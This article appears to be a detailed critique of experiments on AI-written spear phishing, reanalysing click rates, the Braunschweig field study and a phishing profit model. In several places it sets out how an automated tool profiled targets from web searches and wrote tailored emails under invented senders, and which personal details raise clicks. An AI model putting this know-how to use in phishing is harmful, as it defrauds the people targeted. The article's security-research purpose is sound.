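Both of these things probably raised the click rates, and they would have helped a tailored invitation more than a generic email offering a paid workshop to any "Researcher". If so, the experiment exaggerates both the 54% and the gap between the AI emails and the control. *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing* prefers tests on people who don't know they are taking part, and warns that absolute effects from other kinds of study are an especially unreliable guide to what happens in offices. In a field experiment on university employees who hadn't volunteered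 for anything, only 10.0% clicked on automated spear phishing (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

Some participants may never have seen the emails. According to the 2024 version, only 60 of the 101 showed any activity after signing up, either by clicking a link or by claiming their reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggested that the real click rates could therefore be higher, though they left this suggestion out of the published version. The four groups had 44 clicks in total, which is 44% of all participants but 73% of the active ones.

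The 73% figure is probably too high, for the same reason as the higher figures in the Starbucks experiment. The click rate among people who read the emails is probably between 44% and 73%. Nobody can work out the corresponding range for the AI emails alone without knowing how many people in each group were active.

### The case for parity at lower cost

Heiding and colleagues see the results as evidence that an automated tool can now match human experts at far lower cost. To estimate the saving, two of them did the tool's work by hand for four targets. They spent about 23 minutes researching each person and 10 minutes writing the email, or about 34 minutes in all. Checking and editing the tool's work took 92% less time. Each fully automated email took no human time and cost about four cents. Heiding told The Debrief that a technology rarely "simultaneously improves quality and reduces cost",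 as AI does here.

Heiding and colleagues also argue that the experiment favored the human template. An offer of research experience suits students and researchers, but it would probably fail in a company or among the general public. A human attacker would have to write a new template for each kind of recipient, while the tool adapts to each person automatically. They therefore expect AI's advantage to grow with more numerous and varied targets. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because everyone in the experiment had a connection to a university.

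The team also presents the tie as rapid progress, since GPT-4 had lost to human-written email in the Starbucks experiment. Counting all participants in both experiments, the click rate for AI-written email rose from 30% to 54%, while the rate for human-written email fell from 69% to 54%. That fall accounts for more than a third of the narrowing. The offers and participants were different, and the newer tool could research its targets, so the two experiments can't show how much the models themselves had improved. Both models in the newer tool date from 2024, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

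The claim about cost doesn't depend on an exact tie, but the 34 minutes are the time a person needs to research and write an email to one individual, and no participant received an email that a person had produced this way. The human email that got 54% was a single message sent to 24 people. If it took half an hour to write, that is 75 seconds per recipient, and sending it to another hundred students would have taken almost no extra work. The team's profit model nevertheless assumes half an hour of work for every human expert email.

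How much time AI saves therefore depends on how similar the targets are. Someone phishing the students of one university could write one good template and gain little from the tool. Without the tool, an attacker targeting a thousand people in different jobs would have to either send a vague message or spend more than 500 hours on research and writing. The tool could do that work for about $40.

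## The field experiment with 7,741 university employees

The recipients in the 101-person study had volunteered for targeted email, and none received a message that a person had researched and written just for them. Czybik and colleagues addressed both problems with a much larger experiment at TU Braunschweig, a technical university in Germany, and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They sent simulated phishing to 7,741 employees, including researchers, office staff, technicians and working students, as part of the university's compulsory security training.

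Automated spear phishing had a click rate of 10.0%, which the paper says "almost triples" the rate for generic phishing. But the two types of email went mostly to different kinds of employees. Among employees who could have received either, spear phishing got about 1.5 times as many clicks per delivered email as generic messages written by a language model, and 2.1 times as many as generic messages written by a person.

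### The tool and its competitors

The tool started with only a list of email addresses. It searched the web for each address and downloaded the text of the top five results. It then picked out whatever seemed to be about the owner of the address and condensed this into a profile of their work and interests. Finally, it chose a suitable sender from a list of 12 invented people and wrote an email in that person's name. For Dana Ortiz, the fictional lab manager, it might have found her department's staff page and written as the organizer of a course on storing chemicals.

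The invented senders supposedly worked for outside organizations such as conferences, research institutes and training programs, and their addresses used matching web domains. The model also chose the topics, most of which were about university life, such as conference invitations, seminar announcements and proposals to collaborate.

Czybik and colleagues assumed that a careful criminal would avoid commercial AI services to keep the attack secret, so they ran small models on a single graphics card of their own. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to read the web pages, and models with 14 billion parameters to write the profiles and emails. These models were modest even when the team chose them. Small models often produced badly structured emails, so the team further trained the email-writing model on fictional examples from GPT-4o. They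 also read every email before sending it and removed four with inappropriate content.

Three other kinds of email served as comparisons.

| Email | Story | Sent |
|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | Chosen for each person, mostly academic | 3,310 |
| Manual spear phishing | Chosen for each person, with the same senders | 100 |
| Generic, written by a model | Survey about the university's internal communication | 2,165 |
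| Generic, written by a person | Password change for the university's file-sharing service | 2,166 |

A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the manual spear-phishing emails. For each of 100 randomly chosen people, the researcher spent five minutes reading five web pages and two minutes writing. GPT-4o produced three candidates for the generic model-written email, and the team picked one. The human-written password email closely followed a template from the university's earlier phishing exercises.

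A week before the first phishing emails, all employees received a notice that an exercise was coming, with links to training material. It told them to delete any suspicious email without clicking, even if they thought it was part of the exercise. It didn't say when the emails would arrive. The team sent them during working hours over two weeks.

The emails bypassed the university's spam filter. The paper also reports that the university's security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks, so their wording was probably not much of an obstacle. But sending thousands of emails under a dozen names gives defenders other ways to detect an attack. Czybik and colleagues note that once someone had noticed the pattern, the sender names alone could have been used to block this campaign reliably.

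### The published click rates

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Manual spear phishing | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0% click rate for automated spear phishing is a share of emails sent, while the other three rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, it was 10.4%, so the slip slightly understates the tool's success.

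The paper also gives a more exact ratio of personalized to generic phishing click rates, 2.74. That matches the click rate for all spear phishing (10.8%) divided by the rate for all generic phishing (3.9%), so it includes the emails the researcher wrote by hand. Without them, the ratio is 2.6. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the five researchers work, gives two other figures in its press summary, *AI Goes Phishing*. The introduction says that AI-generated phishing is three times as effective as generic phishing, but the main text says 2.4 times, which matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%.

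None of these ratios measures the effect of fluency, because every email in the experiment was competently written, including the two generic ones used as the baseline.

### Comparing people who had information online

The tool needs public information about a person to write them a spear phishing email, and the team found some for 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. The other 3,731 could receive only generic phishing, and they made up 86% of the group that received it. The published comparison is therefore between spear phishing sent to people with an online presence and generic phishing sent mostly to people without one.

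Both groups received the same survey invitation written by the model, but the click rate was 6.8% among employees with public information online and 3.2% among those without it. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. For the password email, the rates were 4.9% and 4.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Employees with no online presence may use their university email less, which could explain the gap for the survey invitation. A larger share of the emails to them also failed to arrive.

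Czybik and colleagues had planned for such a difference. They randomly assigned 600 of the people with public information to receive generic phishing instead, 300 for each email, and a table in their appendix gives the number of clicks. The ratios and significance tests below are calculated from that table and don't appear in the paper.

| Email, sent to people with public information | Clicked, of delivered | Click rate | Spear phishing's rate as a multiple |
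|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | |
| Generic, written by a model | 18 of 264 | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Generic, written by a person | 14 of 283 | 4.9% | 2.1 |

Among all recipients, automated spear phishing had 2.8 times the click rate of the model's generic email, but only a factor of 1.5 is an advantage of spear phishing. That is the ratio of the two click rates among people with public information about them. The remaining factor is 1.8, because those people were 1.8 times as likely to click on the generic email as its recipients in general.

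A two-proportion test shows how easily chance could produce such gaps. If the click rates are p₁ and p₂, the numbers of delivered emails are n₁ and n₂, and p is the click rate in both groups combined, then

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance would produce if both emails were equally effective. As in the Texas experiment, the threshold for statistical significance is 1.96.

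| Automated spear phishing compared with | Difference | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a model | 3.6 points | 1.93 points | 1.85 | 0.06 |
| Generic, written by a person | 5.4 points | 1.86 points | 2.93 | 0.003 |

Spear phishing clearly beat the password email, but its lead over the survey invitation was just short of statistical significance. The paper reports p-values below 0.00001 for the same two comparisons among all recipients. The true ratios are also quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.96 to 2.4 for the model's email and 1.2 to 3.5 for the human one. If the click rates of 10.4% and 6.8% are right, the team would have needed to deliver the survey invitation to about 600 people with public information, instead of 264, to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

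The comparison with the survey invitation also depends on whether click rates are calculated from emails sent or emails delivered. Among people with public information, 96% of the automated spear phishing emails arrived but only 88% of the survey invitations did. Random assignment should have spread dead addresses evenly, and the gap is too large to be chance, but the paper doesn't explain it. As shares of emails sent, the click rates are 10.0% for the spear phishing and 6.0% for the survey invitation, a ratio of 1.7 (p = 0.03). Delivered emails are the better base for judging how persuasive a message was, since nobody can click on an email that never arrived. But the result is weak evidence on either base, because changing the base moves it across the threshold for statistical significance.

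Combining the two generic emails gives 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. Spear phishing had 1.8 times that click rate (p ≈ 0.001), so the tool's emails probably worked better than these two templates, though by less than the headline suggests. According to the paper's summary of costs, an attacker can achieve the 2.74-fold increase "for users with public information", but the published counts for those users don't support that figure.

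### Why people with long profiles clicked least

Before the experiment, the team divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of each person's profile, which the tool had written. They measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Profile length | Automated spear phishing | Both generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 476 tokens | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
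| 477 to 656 tokens | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| More than 656 tokens | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

People with the longest profiles were half as likely as the others to click on spear phishing. Researching them gained the attacker almost nothing over sending a generic email. Among the others, spear phishing had about twice the click rate of generic emails.

Czybik and colleagues had expected more information to make the emails more convincing. They suggest that when the tool had only a few facts about someone, it repeated them and the email stayed short and specific, but when it had many, it paraphrased them and the email became less specific to the person. They support this with three measures of how much wording carried over from one stage to the next.

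| Measure | Short profiles | Medium profiles | Long profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the source text and the profile, from 0 to 1 (60th percentile) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of the profile's tokens that reappeared in the email (median) | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Emails that shared at most two of their 15 most common words with the profile | 65% | 62% | 70% |

The similarity scores fall as profiles get longer, but they don't match the clicks very well. Medium profiles scored much lower than short ones, yet the people they described clicked just as often. The other two measures barely differ between groups.

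The emails based on long profiles may have had more personal detail than those based on short ones, even though they reused a slightly smaller share of the profile's tokens. An email that keeps 17% of an 800-token profile contains 136 of its tokens, while one that keeps 18% of a 400-token profile contains 72. The team also collected clicks anonymously and analyzed them only by group, so they couldn't check whether people were more likely to click on emails that stayed closer to the profile.

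Errors in the profiles are another possibility. The tool sometimes mixed up people with similar names, and a profile that combines two people would tend to be long. In a survey reported in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), incorrect or vague details made people suspicious of personalized phishing. Nobody has reported how many of the long profiles in Braunschweig contained errors.

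The main rival explanation is that people with long profiles are warier. Many of them are probably senior researchers, who have publications and conference talks online. *Wie anfällig sind wir für Phishing?* ("How susceptible are we to phishing?"; Lechtermann, Lanfer and Aschenbruck, 2025) describes a phishing campaign at five universities in Lower Saxony, the German state that includes Braunschweig. People with a master's degree or doctorate clicked less often than people with lower qualifications, according to a survey that only 4.8% of the recipients answered.

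People with long profiles clicked on 5.5% of the generic emails, the same as people with short profiles. This suggests that wariness of all phishing doesn't explain why they clicked less on the other emails. But with only ten clicks in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

They could also be wary of academic invitations in particular, because companies that run worthless conferences for profit already send them to researchers. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices*, an article in German, describes how these companies collect names, paper titles and addresses from PubMed, a database of medical research, and send individually worded invitations that cite the recipient's work. It says many researchers learn to recognize such invitations only with experience. In *Decoding Correlations in Predatory Business Practices and Physicians’ Strategies*, a survey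 of 978 doctors and medical students, about 10% of those at non-academic workplaces found it very hard to tell a real invitation from spam, compared with 5% of those at academic ones.

This would explain why people with long profiles ignored the tool's emails but fell for a staff survey or password notice about as often as their colleagues. Both sources are about medicine, however, and neither tested phishing. The manual spear phishing could have helped decide between the explanations, because a person might have used the extra facts better than the tool did. But the paper doesn't divide those 99 people by profile length, and each group would have had only about 33.

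### Different stories

Random assignment made the groups of recipients comparable, but the emails differed in more than personalization. The tool's emails also had different senders and stories from the generic ones. Someone may have clicked on a conference invitation because it mentioned their research, or because conferences interested them more than surveys.

The password email was particularly easy to outperform. Employees had seen the same kind of email in two exercises in 2024, when 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. Everyone who clicks in such an exercise learns that the email was fake. Czybik and colleagues suggest the drop to 4.1% may mean employees had got better at recognizing generic phishing, though vacations and inactive accounts could also have contributed. Account and password warnings also came last among the ten emails at UC San Diego Health.

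A better story can raise clicks without any personal details. Lechtermann and colleagues sent staff two kinds of generic emails. Those about parcels, banking and streaming, which had many signs of phishing, had an average click rate of 2.3%. Those with fewer signs and stories that fit university life averaged 9.2%, and the most successful, about a new or updated campus card, reached 15.5%. The emails differed in their warning signs as well as their stories, and the conditions differed from those in Braunschweig, but a campus card template might have matched the tool there.

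The team tried only one generic email written by a model and one written by a person, and as in the earlier tests of templates, the significance tests can't account for a lucky or unlucky choice of template. The tool's result depends less on luck in choosing emails because it averages over thousands of different ones, though these drew on only 12 senders.

Two more groups would have helped isolate the effect of personal details: one in which everyone received the same good academic invitation, and one in which each person received an email the tool had written for a randomly chosen colleague, with only the name changed. If those emails had also had a click rate of about 10%, researching each target would have been unnecessary.

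### A person with seven minutes per email

The comparison between the tool and the human researcher is cleaner because both sets of emails went to randomly selected people with public information, drew on five web pages per target and used the same senders, which also led to similar topics. Of the 99 people who received the researcher's emails, 24 clicked. That rate was 2.3 times the rate for the tool's emails, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the true click rate for emails like the researcher's could be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

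The researcher wrote 100 different emails, so one unusually good idea can't explain the result. But all of them came from one phishing expert. Some criminals would do worse, and a few would probably do better. The experiment doesn't show that 24.2% is an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, though Czybik and colleagues treat it as one. A person who spent an hour on each target might well beat it, and so might a strong model.

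A researcher with the same material got more than twice as many clicks as the tool, so the tool had a lot of room for improvement and the facts themselves weren't the main limit. The paper doesn't describe what the researcher did differently, and the follow-up survey provides little evidence, because only 19 of the 498 people who clicked on any of the emails completed it. Four of those 19 had received the researcher's emails.

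In the 101-person study, AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones, but the human-written emails used a template. In Braunschweig, emails written by small models did worse than those written by a person who tailored each message, as an expert spear phisher would.

### Three cents per email

The tool produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours, or one every 45 seconds. Renting a suitable graphics card for that time would cost about $100 at $2 an hour, and the team spent another $20 on web searches, which makes $0.03 per email. Elsewhere the paper gives a budget of $150 for the 3,310 people in the experiment, or nearly $0.05 each, which is also trivial.

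The three cents cover only the running costs. An attacker would also have to build the tool, train the model that writes the emails, register web domains and run a mail server. These costs are mostly fixed, so they matter less as the number of targets grows.

At three cents an email, each of the tool's 330 clicks cost about 30 cents, while each of the researcher's took about 29 minutes of skilled work. To get 330 clicks by hand, the researcher would have had to email roughly 1,400 people, which would have taken 160 hours. A person can therefore make up for some of the tool's speed with better emails, but only when there are few enough targets for one person to handle. These figures don't measure how much each click is worth to the attacker.

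The tool takes far less labor than having an expert write every message, but it gets fewer clicks per target. It costs slightly more than sending a template and gets more clicks per target. The extra clicks matter most to an attacker who can't simply send the template to more people.

### Is the result a lower bound?

Czybik and colleagues call their click rates a lower bound on what such attacks could achieve. They used small models and simple web searches, they warned employees in advance, and the university already ran regular phishing training. BIFOLD goes a little further, saying these features suggest that "the true effect is larger".

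The team cites an earlier experiment on the effect of warnings. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) tested 10,929 employees of a Dutch ministry without their knowledge. About a third of those with no preparation clicked on a simulated phishing email. The click rate was seven percentage points lower among those who had received three emails about how phishing works and how to recognize it. If the warning in Braunschweig reduced clicks by the same proportion, about a fifth, automated spear phishing would have had a click rate of about 13% without it. The warning might have had a stronger effect than the Dutch emails, since it told employees that a test was coming.

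However, a warning that lowered click rates would not necessarily have changed the tool's advantage over generic phishing. If it put off a fifth of the people who would have clicked on each kind of email, the ratios of 1.5 and 2.1 would be the same without it. If it mainly protected people from the generic emails, the ratios would be lower without it. That seems quite possible for the password email, because employees who expected a phishing test had seen that kind of test before. At an organization with no training, the same template might do better and the tool's lead over it might shrink. The warning could also have reduced the tool's advantage by making employees suspicious of invitations from strangers.

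Other features of the experiment made the attack easier than a real one. The emails skipped the spam filter, and the team removed the four unsuitable ones by hand. University employees are also convenient targets, because their work is often public and they expect messages from strangers at other institutions. The tool might find less useful information about a private company's staff, and an outside invitation would be more unusual there.

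The strongest argument is that models have improved. In a small trial with people who had consented, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the team's local models did, although the team didn't measure clicks. Attackers can now use models far more capable than the ones in this experiment, including some they can download and run privately. The researcher's emails also show that the same facts can produce many more clicks. If a newer model matched the researcher's 24.2% click rate among people with public information, its rate would be about 3.6 times that of the generic model-written email.

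## Which personal details make a message convincing

More personal details don't always make an email more effective. At TU Braunschweig, Czybik and colleagues' tool had the least success with the people it had the most information about. Several smaller studies varied how much detail a message contained or what the details were about. Two counted what people did with emails in their own inboxes, while the others relied on people's judgments of messages, which are weaker evidence about real attacks.

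### Details about the employer or the employee

Brachten (2025) ran a large phishing simulation at a professional services firm for a Utrecht University master's thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the emails using data about staff and their jobs, with details about the organization in some emails and about the individual in others. Utrecht University's project page, *Welcome to our study on Generative AI effectiveness in email*, names KPMG as the partner and lists job title, department and office location among the data.

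The personalized emails got significantly more clicks than generic ones, and more recipients completed the requested action. However, Brachten compared them with a historical benchmark, based on generic emails the firm had sent earlier. Staff may have become more or less careful since then, and the earlier emails may have had weaker stories. Utrecht University had described a randomized control group that would receive generic emails, which would have avoided this problem.

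The comparison between the two kinds of personalization doesn't depend on the benchmark. Organizational details led to more completed actions than individual ones, which Brachten hadn't expected. The thesis suggests that very personal emails may make people suspicious. Another possibility is that organizational emails look more like what employers normally send. Dana Ortiz's university might often write to the whole chemistry department about a new system, but a notice that mentioned her job title and office would be unusual. Errors in the details are a less likely explanation, because the project drew partly on internal company records.

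GPT-4o-mini did about as well as GPT-4o, with no significant difference. The smaller model may already have written well enough for this task.

### The right name and a relevant topic

In *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2026) built a tool that could write a personalized phishing email starting from only an email address. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess the owner's name, look for their social media profiles, choose a topic from what it found and write the email. Eight of the 28 students who received one of these emails clicked, compared with one of the 27 who received a generic phishing email.

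Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, but the two groups weren't comparable. The students who got personalized emails had signed up through a form shared by professors of cybersecurity and machine learning courses, and had agreed to let their personal data be used. The university's IT department supplied the other group, all engineering students, and Maroni emailed them about three weeks later. The volunteers may have been expecting a message, which could have made them more willing to click or more suspicious.

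Comparing the 28 volunteers with each other avoids these differences in recruitment.

| Personalized email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 8 of 23 |
| Wrong name | 0 of 5 |
| Relevant topic | 7 of 14 |
| Irrelevant or generic topic | 1 of 14 |

Maroni concludes that the correct name seems to be necessary for success, but five people are too few to establish that. If the name made no difference, there would still be a 16% chance of none of them clicking. The result for topics is stronger, because chance would produce such an uneven split only about 3% of the time. But Maroni didn't assign topics at random. The tool probably found relevant topics more often for students who post a lot in public, and those students may be more likely to click on any email.

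Three students replied to the personalized emails. One recognized the email as phishing, one corrected a mistake about their interests, and one pointed out that the name was wrong, apparently thinking the sender had contacted the wrong person. A wrong name can therefore make an email fail without revealing the fraud, because the reader decides it is meant for someone else.

The tool usually wrote well, but it often used profiles that belonged to somebody else. In an earlier test on 200 people with personal websites or blogs, Maroni judged 93.5% of its emails to be well written. In 85.5% of cases the topic suited the profiles the tool had found, but it suited the real person's profiles in only 50.5%.

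### Job duties and coworkers

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia and colleagues controlled the amount of detail more closely. They asked 180 US workers for facts about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write eight simulated phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Four emails failed to generate, leaving 1,436 responses.

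| Level | Facts given to GPT-4o | Average rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Level 1, plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only level 4 had a clearly higher share of people who would open the link than level 1. Adding job responsibilities barely changed that share.

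The coworker's name seems to have helped only in emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker. At level 4, participants would have opened the link in 47% of the 300 emails of this kind. The published percentages imply that they would have done so in only 12 of the other 58 (21%), which came from a department or other organization, or from a person who didn't mention the coworker. GPT-4o chose the senders and stories, so the two sets may have differed in other ways too. None of the emails pretended to come from the coworker, so the study didn't test the kind of impersonation that worked so well in experiments before language models, in which messages seemed to come from a friend.

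Participants' comments help explain when details backfired. Of 329 remarks about personal details, 109 were negative. One email told a participant to bring lesson plans, though their job didn't involve any. Another mentioned an events coordination team that the participant's workplace didn't have, although the researchers had instructed GPT-4o not to invent departments. Other participants found the details too vague.

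Some emails had plausible details but used the wrong channel. One participant would have looked for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking on an emailed link. Of the 62 remarks about the channel, 58 were negative. An attacker may be able to find out what Ortiz is working on without knowing how her colleagues normally discuss it.

Fluent, correct English can still sound wrong for a particular workplace. Slightly more than half of participants' remarks about style were negative, calling some emails "boilerplate", "mechanical" or too flattering. One participant thought that stock phrases such as "I hope this finds you well" made an email look like a scam. Others trusted an email because its casual tone was typical of their office.

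Personal details may also affect how quickly defenders hear about an attack. Among responses other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If employees did the same at work, a security team would get fewer warnings about the most personalized emails.

### What forewarned readers can't show

The consent page told participants that all the emails were simulated phishing, yet they said they would open the link in 36.9% of cases, so they must have been imagining what they would do without the warning. The differences between levels are more informative than the percentages, but those differences could also be larger or smaller in a busy inbox.

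People taking a survey have a reason to read each email to the end, but an employee between meetings may see only the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. If the employee stops there, a coworker's name further down wouldn't help the attacker, and a wrong job duty wouldn't expose the message. The survey could therefore exaggerate how much correct details help the attacker and how much wrong ones hurt. But a familiar name could also matter more at work, if seeing it stopped a busy person from checking anything else.

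When respondents chose something other than opening the link, they chose to investigate further about half the time. In practice, that might mean phoning a colleague, forgetting about the email, or opening the link to see where it goes. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't separate skill at recognizing phishing from general suspicion.

Participants had also supplied the personal details themselves, so the survey tests the value of accurate details. An attacker has to find these details and may get them wrong.

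### Why a wrong detail can cost more than a missing one

Models may invent details even when they have real facts to use. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used posts from 200 public Instagram accounts to generate more than 18,000 emails with several models. They found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. The posts mentioned eight or nine distinct people, places, organizations or other things on average, but the emails mentioned between 17 and 50, most of them invented. The emails typically included only one or two facts about the person, such as a hobby or a recent trip.

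Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared these emails with about 4,000 real phishing messages from an Anti-Phishing Working Group database. The AI-written emails scored higher on personalization and believability, and people in a user study found them less suspicious. But the two sets of messages also differed in their stories and writing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of personalization. The researchers also never sent the emails to the Instagram users, who would have been best placed to notice false details.

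An invented detail is riskier for an attacker when the target is likely to know it's false. A jazz fan may believe in a fictional festival because they don't know every real one, but people know who their colleagues are. In a test of personalized text messages, one reader rejected a message because "there's no Mike at work" (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*).

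Leaving out a personal detail is less risky than getting one wrong, because people receive plenty of genuine bulk email that contains nothing personal. A wrong detail contradicts something the reader already knows, so they can notice it without knowing anything about phishing.

The attacker's decision depends on how often the detail is right. Suppose that a share b of recipients click on an email without the detail, r click if it is correct and w click if it is wrong. If the tool gets the detail right with probability q, including it increases clicks only when

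q > (b − w) / (r − w)

Suppose that 10% of people click without a personal detail, 14% click when it is correct and 2% click when it is wrong. Adding the detail then raises clicks only if the tool gets it right more than two-thirds of the time. In Maroni's test on personal websites and blogs, the tool used the correct name in 78.5% of emails and chose a topic that suited the real person in 50.5%. With these invented click rates, a detail as reliable as the name would raise clicks from 10% to 11.4%, while one as reliable as the topic would lower them to 8.1%.

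The risk of a mistake grows with the number of details. If each one has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, an email with four details has a 66% chance of containing no mistakes. An attacker can reduce the risk by leaving out anything doubtful. Maroni did this with company names after finding that wrong ones caused errors in later steps and made the emails less believable. Details about an organization are also easier to get right on a large scale, because a fact about the chemistry department is true for everyone who works there.

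### Text messages by students and GPT-4

In the study by Francia and colleagues, 25 volunteers each received 12 printed text messages written for them, half by GPT-4 and half by students at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah. They sorted the messages by how likely they would be to click and marked the point above which they would click. The researchers didn't tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing, but the volunteers knew that someone had written the messages for them to evaluate.

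They would have clicked on 42 of GPT-4's 150 messages (28.0%) and 32 of the students' 150 (21.3%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.147), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9-point lead for the students to a 16.3-point lead for GPT-4. GPT-4's messages were also 41% longer on average, and adjusting for length and topic made its estimated advantage smaller.

The kind of personal detail had a clearer effect. Volunteers would have clicked on 38% of messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about their social media posts. As in the hospital's phishing tests, messages about work seem to have been particularly effective, although there were few volunteers and none received a real text message.

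The students were beginners and had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers rejected about a third of the students' submissions as incomplete or unusable, and added links to many of the others. The comparison therefore leaves out one way AI could help a novice, which is to reliably produce a usable message.

When the researchers asked which messages came from AI, the volunteers were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance. Some took perfect grammar as a sign of AI and a spelling mistake as a sign of a human author. A computer program trained on the messages was right about 89% of the time, even after the researchers removed emojis and made the lengths equal. The program might do worse on messages from other models or writers.

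Local news made the results sound more certain than they were. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* (September 2026) reported that people were more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) said AI often exceeded humans in deceptiveness. Both gave the 28% and 21% figures, but neither said the difference could be due to chance.

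Both articles also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. In the paper, GPT-4 did better than the students for 12 of the 25 volunteers and tied for six, so it matched or outperformed them for 72%. Counting ties as successes raises either side's score. By the same method, the students matched or outperformed GPT-4 for 13 volunteers, or 52%.

KSL added that people were 2.3 times more likely to click on messages that mentioned a coworker than on ones from a generic organization. That number probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, where Francia and colleagues estimated that the odds of choosing to open the link were 2.29 times as high at level 4 as at level 1. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of percentages. People chose to open the link in 31.9% of emails at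 level 1 and 43.0% at level 4, which is 1.35 times as high.

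## What extra clicks are worth to an attacker

Most experiments on AI phishing measure nothing beyond clicks, but an attacker earns nothing until a click leads to money or access. Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate profit with a model that uses the click rates from their 101-person study. They concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. That conclusion depends on counting the labor for a generic email as if someone wrote it afresh for every recipient.

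### The profit model

For each email sent, the model gives

expected profit = p × q × m − w × t − C

Here p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the conversion rate (the share of clicks that earn the attacker money) and m is the payoff from each success. The attacker spends t hours on each email and could earn w an hour in an ordinary job. C is all other costs.

Heiding and colleagues set m at $136, based on security industry estimates, and used 2.35% as their middle estimate of q. They assumed that spam filters start blocking a web domain after about 100 emails and that a new domain costs $1, which adds one cent per email. Running the AI adds another four cents. For w they used both the average US wage of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25.

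An automated email therefore brings in 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or about $1.72. Subtracting five cents leaves $1.67. Heiding and colleagues allowed one minute of human time per email, so an attacker could send 60 an hour and make about $100, or about $66 after subtracting the US wage.

| Email | Click rate | Minutes of work per email | Profit per hour, US wage | Profit per hour, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
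| Generic (control) | 11.5% | 15 | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | 30 | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| Fully automated | 53.8% | 1 | $65.70 | $98.00 |

The figure of 50 probably comes from comparing the automated emails with the human expert's. The 2024 version used a Russian wage of $5.47 for attackers abroad. At that wage and a 7.9% conversion rate, the automated emails earned $338.60 an hour and the expert's earned $6.10, a ratio of about 55. In the published version, which uses the global wage, the ratio is 36 at the same conversion rate and about 82 at the middle rate. The ratio varies so much because it divides by the expert's profit, which is close to zero. At the US wage the expert loses money, so the ratio is meaningless.

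### Sending one template to 10,000 people

The generic email in the experiment was a template, but the model includes 15 minutes of work for each copy. At the US wage, the attacker therefore spends $8.64 on labor to earn 37 cents.

A criminal would write the email once and send it to everyone. The table shows the results for 10,000 recipients, with all other assumptions unchanged and amounts rounded to the nearest $10.

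| | Generic, 15 minutes per recipient | Generic, 15 minutes in total | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,154 | 1,154 | 5,385 |
| Revenue | $3,690 | $3,690 | $17,210 |
| Sending and AI costs | $100 | $100 | $500 |
| Labor at the US wage | $86,380 | $10 | $5,760 |
| Profit | −$82,790 | $3,580 | $10,950 |

The generic campaign goes from a large loss to a profit, and the AI campaign earns about three times as much as the template. These figures leave out the cost of building the AI tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120 for 260 hours of an engineer's time. An attacker who has to pay for the tool would lose about $5,170 on the first 10,000 automated emails. The tool would become more profitable than the template after about 22,000 recipients.

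Profit per hour is also a poor measure when an attack takes little human labor. The template would earn about $14,300 per hour of labor, over 200 times as much as the AI tool. The tool's figure is based on one minute of human time per email, although Heiding and colleagues say elsewhere that fully automated emails need none. If each email took 30 seconds, the tool would earn $166 an hour instead of $66.

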